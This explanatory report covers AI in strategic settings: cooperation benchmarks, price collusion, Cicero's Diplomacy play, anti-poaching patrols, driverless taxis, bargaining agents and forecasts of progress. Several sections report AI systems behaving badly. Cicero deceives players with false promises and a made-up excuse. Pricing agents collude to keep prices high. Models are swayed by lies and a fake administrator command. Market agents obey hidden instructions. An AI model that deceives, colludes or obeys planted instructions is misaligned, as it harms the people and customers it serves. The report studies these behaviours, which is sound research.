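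The wording of the rules mattered too. In a bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original rules, and 65% to 67% when the researchers described the same payoffs more formally or more briefly. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time under all three descriptions. Only the original rules used the word "bluff", which may have made GPT-4o-mini less likely to do it. A bluffing rate from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave under another.

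### Open problems of cooperation

In 2020, Allan Dafoe and colleagues grouped the open problems of cooperative AI under four headings. Understanding means predicting what others want, believe and will do. Communication means sharing information, which is harder when a player might gain by lying. Commitment means making promises or threats that others can rely on. Institutions are the rules, markets and reputations that make cooperation worthwhile.

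Understanding people requires more than finding an equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Systems*, an essay on computer agents that work with people, describes negotiating programs that accounted for people's altruism and selfishness and did better than equilibrium strategies. It also reports that people trusted computer negotiators as much as human ones but treated the computers less fairly.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 language models handle such problems in 1,535 written scenarios about AI risks, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each scenario has the structure of one of six simple games. In the main test, each model played a copy of itself. The table shows how often the result had the highest total payoff.

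| Game | Average of 15 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 98% | 59% | 2% |
| Chicken | 77% | 92% | 91% | 54% |
| Battle of the sexes | 47% | 68% | 40% | 50% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 70% | 31% | 20% |
| Simple coordination | 80% | 91% | 81% | 88% |
| No conflict | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is worst for both. The delivery company's price game has the same structure, and cutting the price corresponds to driving straight on.

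Across all the scenarios, the models reached the best total payoff 61% of the time. That rate reflects incentives as well as skill, because a self-interested player should defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and a player in the stag hunt who doubts the other hunter has good reason to hunt hare. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time. The stories evidently made some of them more cooperative, so a model's behaviour in an abstract game may be a poor guide to its behaviour in a realistic one.

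The researchers then added communication, commitment and outside help to the scenarios for six of the models. A trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each player helped most, raising the share of best outcomes from 62% to 93%. In the prisoner's dilemma, a recommendation doesn't make cooperating more profitable, so models that cooperated there were following advice against their own interests. A company might not want its agent to do that unless the rival's agent did too.

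Messages and contracts backfired in the game of chicken. Models often drove straight when they were told the other driver would swerve, and the crash rate rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts.

Newer models may coordinate better, at least with copies of themselves. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above a Nash equilibrium benchmark in nearly all of its two-player games. But all the players in a game were copies of one model, so a shared habit could be mistaken for good coordination. In Cobben and colleagues' tests, pairing different models lowered the score by six points on average. Games with more players were too expensive to run on the two newest models. In the larger games that required coordination or avoiding congestion, eight of the open-weight models scored below the benchmark.

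### High prices without an agreement

Dafoe and colleagues also warned that better cooperation can harm outsiders. When competing firms cooperate on prices, their customers pay for it.

Repeating the price game makes this possible. If both firms charge £5, one that cuts to £4 earns an extra £100 at first. But if the other firm responds by charging £4 from then on, the firm that cut first does best to go back to £5, where it now earns £350 a day instead of £500. That loss soon outweighs the initial gain, so both firms can keep their prices high without discussing them. Repetition adds equilibria of this kind, which makes the selection problem worse.

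Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs can learn to collude. They had Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market, with no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate except through prices. With two firms, profits typically ended 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the old price. This response is important evidence of collusion, because programs that had merely failed to learn to compete would have had no reason to punish a price cut. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), the stability of these prices depends on the timing of price changes and on what each program can observe.

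Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, too many for any real firm to run on live customers. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that competitors may be able to exploit such programs. Language models do not need this long training. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that agents based on GPT-4 reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 rounds, although their instructions never mentioned collusion. When the researchers told the agents that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

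*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies of collusion use identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms have different models, instructions and information. Two copies of GPT-4 may keep prices high partly because they reason alike.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. This fits the simulations, but the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in pricing, and couldn't see what the programs had learned. Competition law generally prohibits agreements to fix prices, so it may not cover firms whose programs arrive at high prices separately.

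## Systems that join prediction, behaviour models and strategy

Some tasks require a system to forecast what people will do, plan ahead and deal with parties who have their own aims, all at once. Researchers have built a few systems that do this, each combining learned parts with parts designed by people.

### Why self-play fails at Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. A player wins by holding 18 of them. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, and then everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so players need allies, but no promise is binding.

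In Diplomacy, a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in one turn, but this alone didn't make self-play fail. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely on games against itself, without conversation between players. DORA became superhuman in the two-player version. In the full seven-player game, six copies of DORA easily beat a single program that had learned from human games, but one copy of DORA did badly against six such programs.

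DORA had apparently learned an equilibrium that people don't play, another case of the equilibrium selection problem. More self-play wouldn't fix this, because games between copies of a program don't show which customs people follow. The problem is worse when players can talk, because nothing steers two programs that develop a language together towards English.

### Planning around what people do

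A program that only copies people tends to play worse than they do. It can also learn false connections between what players said and what they did. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, therefore combines imitation with planning. According to Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, its planner assumes that each player wants to do well but also tends to play as people usually do:

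U = u(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the player's policy, u is its expected value, and τ is an imitation network's forecast of what a person would do. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ is the weight on staying close to human play. The planner gives each action a probability proportional to τ × e^(Q/λ), where Q is the action's average value. This is the logit choice rule with each action weighted by how common it is among people.

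Suppose people in a certain position attack their ally 20% of the time and otherwise keep the alliance, and attacking is worth 1 point more. If λ is 10, the planner predicts a 22% chance of an attack, close to the human rate. The predicted chance rises to 40% if λ is 1 and to 97% if λ is 0.2.

Cicero used a penalty for departing from human play, with its strength set by λ. It used a higher λ to predict other players than to choose its own orders, so its predictions stayed close to human behaviour, but its own orders could depart from human habits when that gave better results. It learned to estimate the value of positions through self-play, with the same penalty keeping the games close to human play.

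The imitation network also takes the conversation as input, so a reply can change the plan. In one position, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. When England agreed, the planner estimated an 85% chance that England's fleet would withdraw, and France pulled its own fleet back. When England refused, the planner estimated about a 90% chance of an attack, so France attacked with its fleet and left its armies on the coast to defend. When England asked France to vacate two territories as well, France withdrew its fleet but kept its armies where they were.

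The approach also works without conversation. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 200-game tournament with 62 people and two versions of a program called Diplodocus. Both versions scored higher on average than anyone else among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes a game against Diplodocus. Diplodocus entered one of his home territories, then repeatedly ordered its units to support his. This support had no tactical use but looked like an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack.

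### Tying messages to plans

Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion weights, and the team trained it further on 12.9 million messages from human games. A model that only imitated those messages might promise moves that the planner had not chosen. The team therefore labelled each training message with an intent, a list of the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation stopped there. A separate network, trained on conversations in which the players seemed to be telling the truth, predicted these orders.

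The language model then learned to write messages that fitted the intents. During play, the planner supplied the intent. If the planner chose to move into Bulgaria with an ally's help, for example, the model might ask the ally for support there. Experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model that was given neither the board nor the intents.

Sixteen classifiers then filtered out nonsensical messages, and a second filter rejected messages that made the intended orders seem less likely. A third estimated how each message would change the other players' behaviour and blocked those that would hurt Cicero's position, such as one telling a player where Cicero planned to attack them.

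Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The opponents did not know they were playing a program. Turns lasted only five minutes, which probably helped hide its mistakes.

Cicero learned from data how to make forecasts, evaluate positions and use language. People designed the way these parts fit together, and this design was the main limitation. The planner related conversations only to the current turn's orders, so it couldn't account for how a broken promise might hurt Cicero later in the game. It also couldn't plan a question or an explanation.

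### How honest and persuasive Cicero was

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described Cicero as largely honest. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disagreed in *AI Deception* (2023) after reading the game transcripts. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England it would defend that sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany it was ready to attack. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and later told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

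The planner recalculated after every message, so some broken promises may have matched the plan when Cicero made them. That can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had agreed to the attack before it made the promise. In a test, the filter caught only about 65% of messages that contradicted the plan, so some false promises would have got through. The girlfriend remark was more likely an imitation of human chat than a strategy, since the planner handled only military orders.

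Cicero could also mislead people by saying nothing. Zijlstra explains that when Cicero planned to attack someone, the filters rejected every honest message as harmful to Cicero's position, so Cicero sent nothing. It often apologised on the next turn for not having seen the other player's message in time. Players usually forgave the silence unless it happened repeatedly.

Park and colleagues' examples show that Cicero deceived people, but not how often. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 24 new games. Before each round of talks, people recorded the moves they planned, and they marked the messages in which they lied. A program compared what players said with what they did.

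| | Cicero to people | People to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Messages that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did, although they trusted it less. But in a check, only about half of the broken commitments that the program flagged were real, so the first row is weak evidence. The persuasion figures are more reliable, because 81% of the successes the program flagged were real.

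Human players may have ignored Cicero's good suggestions because they came from a bot, so these results don't show that it argued badly. The players knew that a bot was taking part, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which players were bots. They also lied more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it and 2% of those to one another.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, a copy would have won about 14 games. Cicero still had a real tactical advantage, because it held more supply centres on average than people playing the same country.

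Conversation seems to have contributed little to that advantage. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The games had no human players, who might respond more to a good conversation.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that human players who discussed specific moves or built rapport tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlations were modest, at 0.24 and 0.20, and players who are already doing well may simply have more to talk about.

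### General language models at the same game

Cicero needed records of human games, a planner and specially trained filters. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary language models could play without any of these. Their software describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and lets the models exchange messages. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion weights.

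OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 41.2 on a scale that rewards survival, supply centres and early wins. Kimi K2 scored 40.6, and the small models scored around 30. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. No humans played, so the scores can't be compared with Cicero's.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with the basic prompt and 9 with one that strongly emphasised attacking. Small models had been leaving most of their units in place, so their poor results were partly due to excessive caution, which a change of prompt could correct.

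Duffy and colleagues also checked whether four models kept their promises. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of them and Kimi K2 broke 51%. These figures are not comparable with Cicero's 0.8%, which is a share of all messages, most of which contained no promise. Another language model judged what counted as a promise, and its judgements agreed only moderately across repeat runs. Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes, because many orders were invalid. Promises to support another player's unit were the ones models broke most often, and those orders are also the hardest to write correctly.

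The models were easy to manipulate. Duffy and colleagues made every other power Turkey's enemy and told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument. A message containing a fake administrator command shifted the other powers' attitudes more than twice as far as the best ordinary approach. All the targets were copies of one small model, so stronger models may resist better.

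Training a language model on Diplomacy still helps it play. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned one for the version of the game without conversation. Playing alone against six copies of an opponent, the model averaged 23% of the available points, compared with about 14% for an equal player. The opponents included Cicero, but without the search that normally improves its moves.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's learned values to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive. A person could use these warnings without letting a program play for them.

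The language models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones would probably give fewer invalid orders, but tests against other programs can't show whether they would be good allies for people.

### Patrols against poachers

Wildlife rangers face a simpler strategic problem than Diplomacy players, but they have much less data. Suppose a ranger can guard one of two areas each day. A poacher gains 6 in the first area or 2 in the second, but nothing if he meets the ranger.

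If the ranger guards the first area with probability x, the poacher expects 6(1 − x) there and 2x in the second area. These are equal when x is 75%, so the ranger should choose at random, with a 75% chance of guarding the first area. The poacher then averages 1.5 in either area. The game has the same structure as the one with two depots, so the plan works even against a perfectly rational poacher who knows the probabilities.

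Real poachers make mistakes, and modelling those mistakes changes the ranger's best plan. Suppose poachers follow the logit rule with a sensitivity of 0.5. The ranger should then guard the first area about 88% of the time, because some poachers will still go there despite the higher risk. This lowers their average gain to 1.37. But if the model is wrong and the poacher is perfectly rational, he will always choose the second area and gain 1.76 on average. Compared with planning for a perfectly rational poacher, using the learned model lowers the average gain by 0.13 if the model is right and raises it by 0.26 if it is wrong.

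The best-known system of this kind is PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, from Milind Tambe's research group, which also worked on ARMMAN's calls. PAWS learns from rangers' records where poachers set snares, using information such as distance from roads and past patrols. The records are incomplete because rangers find snares only where they walk, and they miss some even there. Snares are also rare, and in one park there were about 200 records without snares for every record with them.

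People had to supply knowledge that the data lacked. An early version divided the land into a grid and suggested routes that were too steep to walk. After trials in Uganda and Malaysia, Fei Fang and colleagues redesigned it to follow ridges, streams and other features that rangers use.

In 2017, Shahrzad Gholami and colleagues reported a five-month field test in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth Protected Area. Rangers found roughly ten times as many signs of snaring per kilometre in areas where the model predicted high risk as in the others. In 2020, Lily Xu and colleagues reported encouraging results from further tests in Uganda and Cambodia.

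These results are good evidence that the forecasts work but much weaker evidence that the strategy does, because they don't show that poaching fell or that poachers didn't move elsewhere. A fair test would randomly assign different patrol plans to whole parks, or large areas within them, and count animals or snares over several years. Researchers have also applied decision-focused learning to such games, training the poacher model so that it leads to good patrols, but mainly in simulations and laboratory experiments.

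### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has far more data than a ranger and much less time to decide. *Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an autonomous car and the people around it don't form a team, because they have no common destination. They aren't opponents either, since they share an interest in avoiding a crash.

The taxi's software uses cameras, radar and lasers to locate nearby vehicles and people. It then forecasts several possible paths for each, with a probability for every path, and chooses a path for the taxi. In 2023, researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator, published a forecasting method called MotionLM, which divides movement into short steps and predicts each step much as a language model predicts the next word. It can forecast the paths of interacting road users together, which helps it avoid forecasts in which two cars occupy the same place.

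Forecasts that ignore the taxi's own actions can make it too cautious. Suppose it needs to join a busy lane, and the driver behind will slow down only if the taxi starts to move across. A forecast based only on the driver's present speed shows no gap, so the taxi waits indefinitely. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. The remedy is to predict how the driver would respond to each path the taxi might take, but an overconfident prediction could cause a crash.

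Waymo's driving system learns much of its perception, forecasting and planning from data, including simulated driving. Engineers still add detailed maps and a separate layer that checks the chosen path.

Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo's own later figures, for 127 million miles up to September 2025, showed a similar advantage.

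The comparison has limits besides the authors' employer. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, so the benchmark depends on an adjustment for unreported ones. Deaths are also too rare for a firm conclusion. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles, so a total of zero would be only weak evidence of greater safety.

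Good average performance can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Drivers must stop for these buses whether or not they can see a child, so correctly predicting what visible road users would do would not have been enough to follow this rule.

### The American spectrum auction

The designers of the American broadcast spectrum auction reduced the need for a behaviour model by making the best strategy simple. The government offered each television station a price for its licence and lowered the offer over successive rounds. An owner with one station did best by staying in while the offer exceeded the licence's value to her and leaving once it didn't, so she didn't need to guess what other owners would do. An owner with several stations could still gain by holding some back to raise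 the price of the rest.

Stations that left the auction had to fit into the remaining channels without interfering with one another. The auction software had to check this before it lowered a station's price. If the station would no longer fit, its price stopped falling and the government bought the licence. CAIDA notes that nobody knows a reliably fast method for this packing problem.

Kevin Leyton-Brown's team used simulated auctions to generate typical packing problems, then had a program search for the combination of algorithms that solved them best. The resulting solver ran eight algorithms in parallel and, in a later simulation, solved more than 95% of problems within the short time available. When the solver ran out of time, the auction treated the station as one that wouldn't fit, so a failure could make the government pay too much but couldn't cause interference. The auction paid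 broadcasters over $10 billion and reduced the national debt by over $7 billion. Because it was a single event, we can't tell how much a different design would have raised.

### Agents that bargain for people

Language models can now buy and sell for people even when no auction designer has simplified the task. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which some agents act for customers and others for businesses. In a typical experiment, 100 customer agents searched 300 businesses for meals or home repairs.

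The best models came close to the ideal result when the software showed them the most suitable businesses, but did much worse when they had to search for themselves. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. Some also paid the wrong business after reading instructions hidden in its messages. The models had learned to converse and compare offers, but the researchers had designed the market, and presenting offers differently might reduce the preference for speed.

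In Project Deal, a trial Anthropic described in 2026, Claude models negotiated over real goods for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, and completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, some people had a stronger model and others a weaker one. The stronger model got better prices on average, but people with the weaker one didn't seem to notice they were doing worse. The participants were colleagues trading inexpensive belongings, so the trial is weak evidence about bargaining between strangers with a lot to lose.

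## How quickly each area is likely to advance

Language models now write software and negotiate over second-hand goods, but they may improve faster at one than the other. The usual reason for expecting uneven progress is that tasks differ in their data and feedback.

### The argument from data and checking

AI advances quickly where data are plentiful and results are easy to check, as in perception, language, coding and two-player games. Progress will be slower in human behaviour and open-ended dealings with people, where these conditions do not hold.

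The conclusion doesn't yet follow. The fact that vans go fast on motorways doesn't show that they go slowly everywhere else. The conclusion requires the stronger claim that AI advances quickly only where both conditions hold, and the assumption that skills learned in one area don't carry over to another.

The time and money needed to check whether a system has improved vary a great deal. To have a good chance of detecting that a new version succeeds 55% of the time instead of 50%, a developer needs roughly 1,600 trials of each version. If each trial is a software test that takes one second, the testing takes less than an hour. If each trial is an hour's negotiation with someone who is paid £15, the testing takes 3,200 hours and costs £48,000, and the developer has to start again for the next version.

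### Cognitive dark matter

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) applies this reasoning to the human mind. AI systems learn mostly from what people write and do, which leaves out much of the thinking behind it. Few people write down the moment they noticed they were confused, or how they guessed that a friend was upset. The title compares these hidden mental processes to dark matter, which astronomers can't see but infer from its gravity. These processes include monitoring one's own thinking (metacognition), changing approach when something fails, learning throughout life, and understanding other people.

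Mineault and colleagues adapt a three-level classification of AI abilities from earlier work. They place visual perception and language at the top level, planning and decision-making at "partial progress", and social reasoning and lifelong learning at "rarely explored". This is close to CAIDA's division. However, "rarely explored" describes how much researchers have studied an ability rather than how well systems perform. The top rating for visual perception also fits poorly with the trouble models have had reading clocks.

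In one of the paper's examples, the team asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but usually included impossible positions, such as one where it was White's turn and Black was already in check. The team calls this a failure of metacognition, which is plausible, but the example doesn't fit well with the data-and-checking argument, because checking was easy and the models still didn't do it. The program had already loaded a chess library that could have caught the mistake.

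In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord observed that agents' results on long tasks roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. If the risk were exactly constant, an agent's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Mineault and colleagues find a ratio of about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, and 0.04 for people. They conclude that models recover from some of their mistakes but people recover from many more, and that this difference has not narrowed since GPT-4, even though the 50% horizon has grown 240-fold.

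But the varied difficulty of METR's tasks could produce the same ratio. If half the tasks carried 20 times as much risk of failure per minute as the other half, the ratio would be 0.21 for an agent that never recovered from a mistake. The steady ratio may therefore reflect the choice of tasks more than a missing mental ability.

As a remedy, the paper proposes training models on records of how people think, such as eye movements, spoken commentary and brain scans. It points out that the large brain-imaging datasets mostly cover vision and language, where AI is already strong. But developers have rarely trained models on brain scans, so the lack of scans for other areas can't explain much of AI's present unevenness. Vision and language probably dominate both brain imaging and AI because pictures and sentences are easy to show to people and to feed to machines.

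### Moravec's paradox

An older idea also predicts that some everyday skills will come last. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. He thought this was because evolution has refined animals' sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so we use these skills without noticing, while abstract reasoning is recent and comparatively crude. Reading other people's intentions is also an old skill, so on this view it should be hard for machines too.

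Moravec was right about robots, which still struggle with housework. He also classed perception as a hard problem, but it is now the standard example of a mature area. Engineers couldn't write rules by hand for recognising a cat. Perception advanced once networks could learn from online photographs instead. Nobody has uploaded a comparable record of how people move their fingers when they fold a shirt. The supply of data therefore explains both the progress in perception and the slower progress in robotics, while Moravec's argument from evolution explains only the latter.

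The paradox partly reflects which tasks people choose to discuss. They leave out tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as telling day from night in a photograph, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices.

### How well the argument fits past progress

Coding and mathematics fit the argument well, since programs can check most of the results and scores have risen very fast. Workplace evidence is also consistent with the argument. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), AI raised productivity by 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, but had weaker or negative effects on tasks that need more judgement. This is only indirect evidence about the tools, because productivity also depends on how people use them.

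Some areas advanced quickly with either a large supply of human examples or a reliable automatic way to score results, but not both. AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games and used no human games. Language models learned to write decent school essays from a huge supply of text, although no program can reliably mark an essay.

In other cases, progress was slow even though both conditions held. A program can draw a million clock faces and label each with the right time, yet the best model in the 2026 AI Index read clocks correctly only about half the time. Developers may have had little reason to work on clocks, so Nim is a better counterexample. AlphaZero-style programs could play unlimited games of Nim, with a perfect check at the end of each, but still failed with seven heaps, mainly because of limits on what the network could learn.

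Tests that are easy to run can also be flawed. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, ranging from 2% of the mathematics questions in MMLU to 42% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Flaws on that scale can make an area seem to have stalled when the models are still improving.

### Whether behaviour and strategy really lack data

Human behaviour meets the two conditions more often than the argument implies. By evening, the delivery company knows whether somebody answered the door for each parcel. A video site learns within seconds whether a viewer clicked on its suggestion. AI100's *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?*, part of that panel's 2021 report, described the near-universal use of deep neural networks to predict how people respond to recommendations. Predicting such routine behaviour is one of AI's largest commercial uses.

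New situations lack data. No record shows how customers would react to a charge that no company has ever made, and the Lucas critique is a reason not to extrapolate from their reactions to earlier charges. For individuals, the missing data are often private, such as a customer's dentist's appointment at ten, which isn't in the company's data.

Progress can also look slow because there is little left to improve. Models already capture about 96% of the predictable variation in people's average choices between gambles, so test scores in that area would stay almost flat over the next five years while coding scores kept rising.

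The argument applies much better to open-ended strategy. A negotiating system's performance depends on who it negotiates with, and recruiting people is slow and expensive. Developers could cut the cost of trials by using simulated people, as researchers have done for Hanabi, but the system may learn to exploit the simulation's errors. For example, if simulated customers wrongly accept any price after a third apology, the system will learn to apologise three times.

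### Why the gaps might close quickly

A language model uses the same weights for everything, so a habit it learns on checkable problems, such as testing a guess before relying on it, may help with problems that nobody can check. The data-and-checking argument instead treats each area as if a separate system had to learn it, as was the case in 2017, when Libratus could play only poker. OpenAI did not build GPT-4 to forecast survey experiments, but the effects it predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. Ordinary text, including novels, reviews, court reports and public quarrels, also contains a lot of evidence about how people behave, so an area without its own dataset may still be well covered.

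Some apparently lasting limits have also been overcome within months. ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to largely solved between March and September 2026, the best BabyVision score rose from 50% to 90% (with help from Python), and agents that did not improve with practice at a card game in July were improving with it by October. Smith reports that the 2026 AI100 panel considers AI to be already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, all of which people had believed to be beyond its reach.

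AI now helps with AI research, so progress in coding could speed up progress in the other areas. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one part of the software for training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve later found better versions of counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm for strategic play.

The record of the past two years makes this case hard to dismiss. Its weakest part is the assumption that skills carry over to predicting people. Binz and colleagues found that training models to reason better made them slightly worse at predicting human choices, and that the gap grew over four generations of Qwen models. A model that reasons well may predict that people will reason equally well.

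Faster research may also widen the gap between areas. Suppose a coding experiment takes ten weeks of programming and two weeks of computing, while a study of customers takes two weeks of programming and ten weeks of waiting to see what the customers do. If AI makes programming ten times faster, the coding experiment shrinks from 12 weeks to 3, but the customer study only shrinks to 10.2. A company with millions of users can run many such studies at once, but it can't make any of them finish sooner.

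### Why progress might slow

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through her eyes as the largest language models take from text. He wants systems that learn from video to predict in general terms what will happen next, rather than predicting every pixel. If he is right, robots will lag until someone makes that method work. His argument applies less to negotiation, much of which takes place in words. He has also argued that small errors must build up until a long answer goes wrong, but this assumes that models can't correct their mistakes, and agents increasingly correct theirs.

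Ord's more recent objection is that models learn less from each hour of computing as tasks get longer. A model that learns to predict text is corrected at every word. A model that works on a task for hours and then receives only a pass or fail result gets at most one bit of information, and an average of 0.47 bits if it passes one time in ten. Developers can add checks along the way, but this is easier for software than for negotiation, where nobody can tell partway through whether an early concession was wise. The objection therefore strengthens the case for uneven progress, even if it doesn't show that progress will slow overall.

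Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since well before chatbots that neural networks fail on unfamiliar cases and also need explicit symbolic reasoning. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* came out shortly before some of the fastest progress in the field's history. But many of the best recent results come from models that run Python or a proof checker, which is partly what he recommended. In 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would manage at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks cover code, mathematics and human behaviour, including watching a new film and explaining the characters' conflicts and motives.

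The AI100 panel also found that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the leading models costs too much (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). It expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. If these methods work, progress need not slow. A shortage of text would matter less for coding, where programs can generate new problems and check the answers, than for areas that depend on records of people.

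### Earlier forecasts, area by area

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones. About a fifth of those contacted (352 people) replied, and only a few dozen judged each milestone. The table gives the median estimate of the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each one.

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
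| --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019, though not in that tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots in 2025 demonstrations were still slower than people |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but did not meet these conditions |
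| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Language models did so for most major languages by about 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 could do so in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper in 2025; the best student scored 90 |

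Some of these dates are matters of judgement, and DeepSeek's model took the Putnam exam after the competition. Even so, the researchers' forecasts were a few years too late for writing and code, about 25 years too late for competition mathematics, and too early for laundry. Mathematics advanced sooner than they expected partly because solutions are easy to check. None of the 32 milestones involved predicting what people would do or negotiating with them, so the survey doesn't show how well researchers forecast progress in those areas.

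The AI100 panels made a similar mistake in both directions. Their 2021 report noted that the optimistic 2016 predictions about self-driving cars had failed, mainly because driving demands exceptional safety in complicated surroundings. The same report's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?* listed what remained to be done.

| Challenge in 2021 | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
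| Win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a computer can check | Google and OpenAI models reached gold-medal scores in 2025, but with written proofs that people marked |
| Pass for human in conversation (the Turing test) | In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute tests |
| Work in a team for a long time without seeming noticeably non-human | No comparable result |
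| Beat the football World Cup champions with robots by 2050 | Open |
| Do autonomous research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050 | AI speeds up research, but people still set most of its goals |
| Generalise, understand causes, and follow human norms | No agreed test |

AI has progressed most on challenges that have a clear test and don't require a physical body. This pattern supports the argument about data and checking, but it also partly reflects how progress is measured, because nobody could show that a system had met a challenge with no agreed test.

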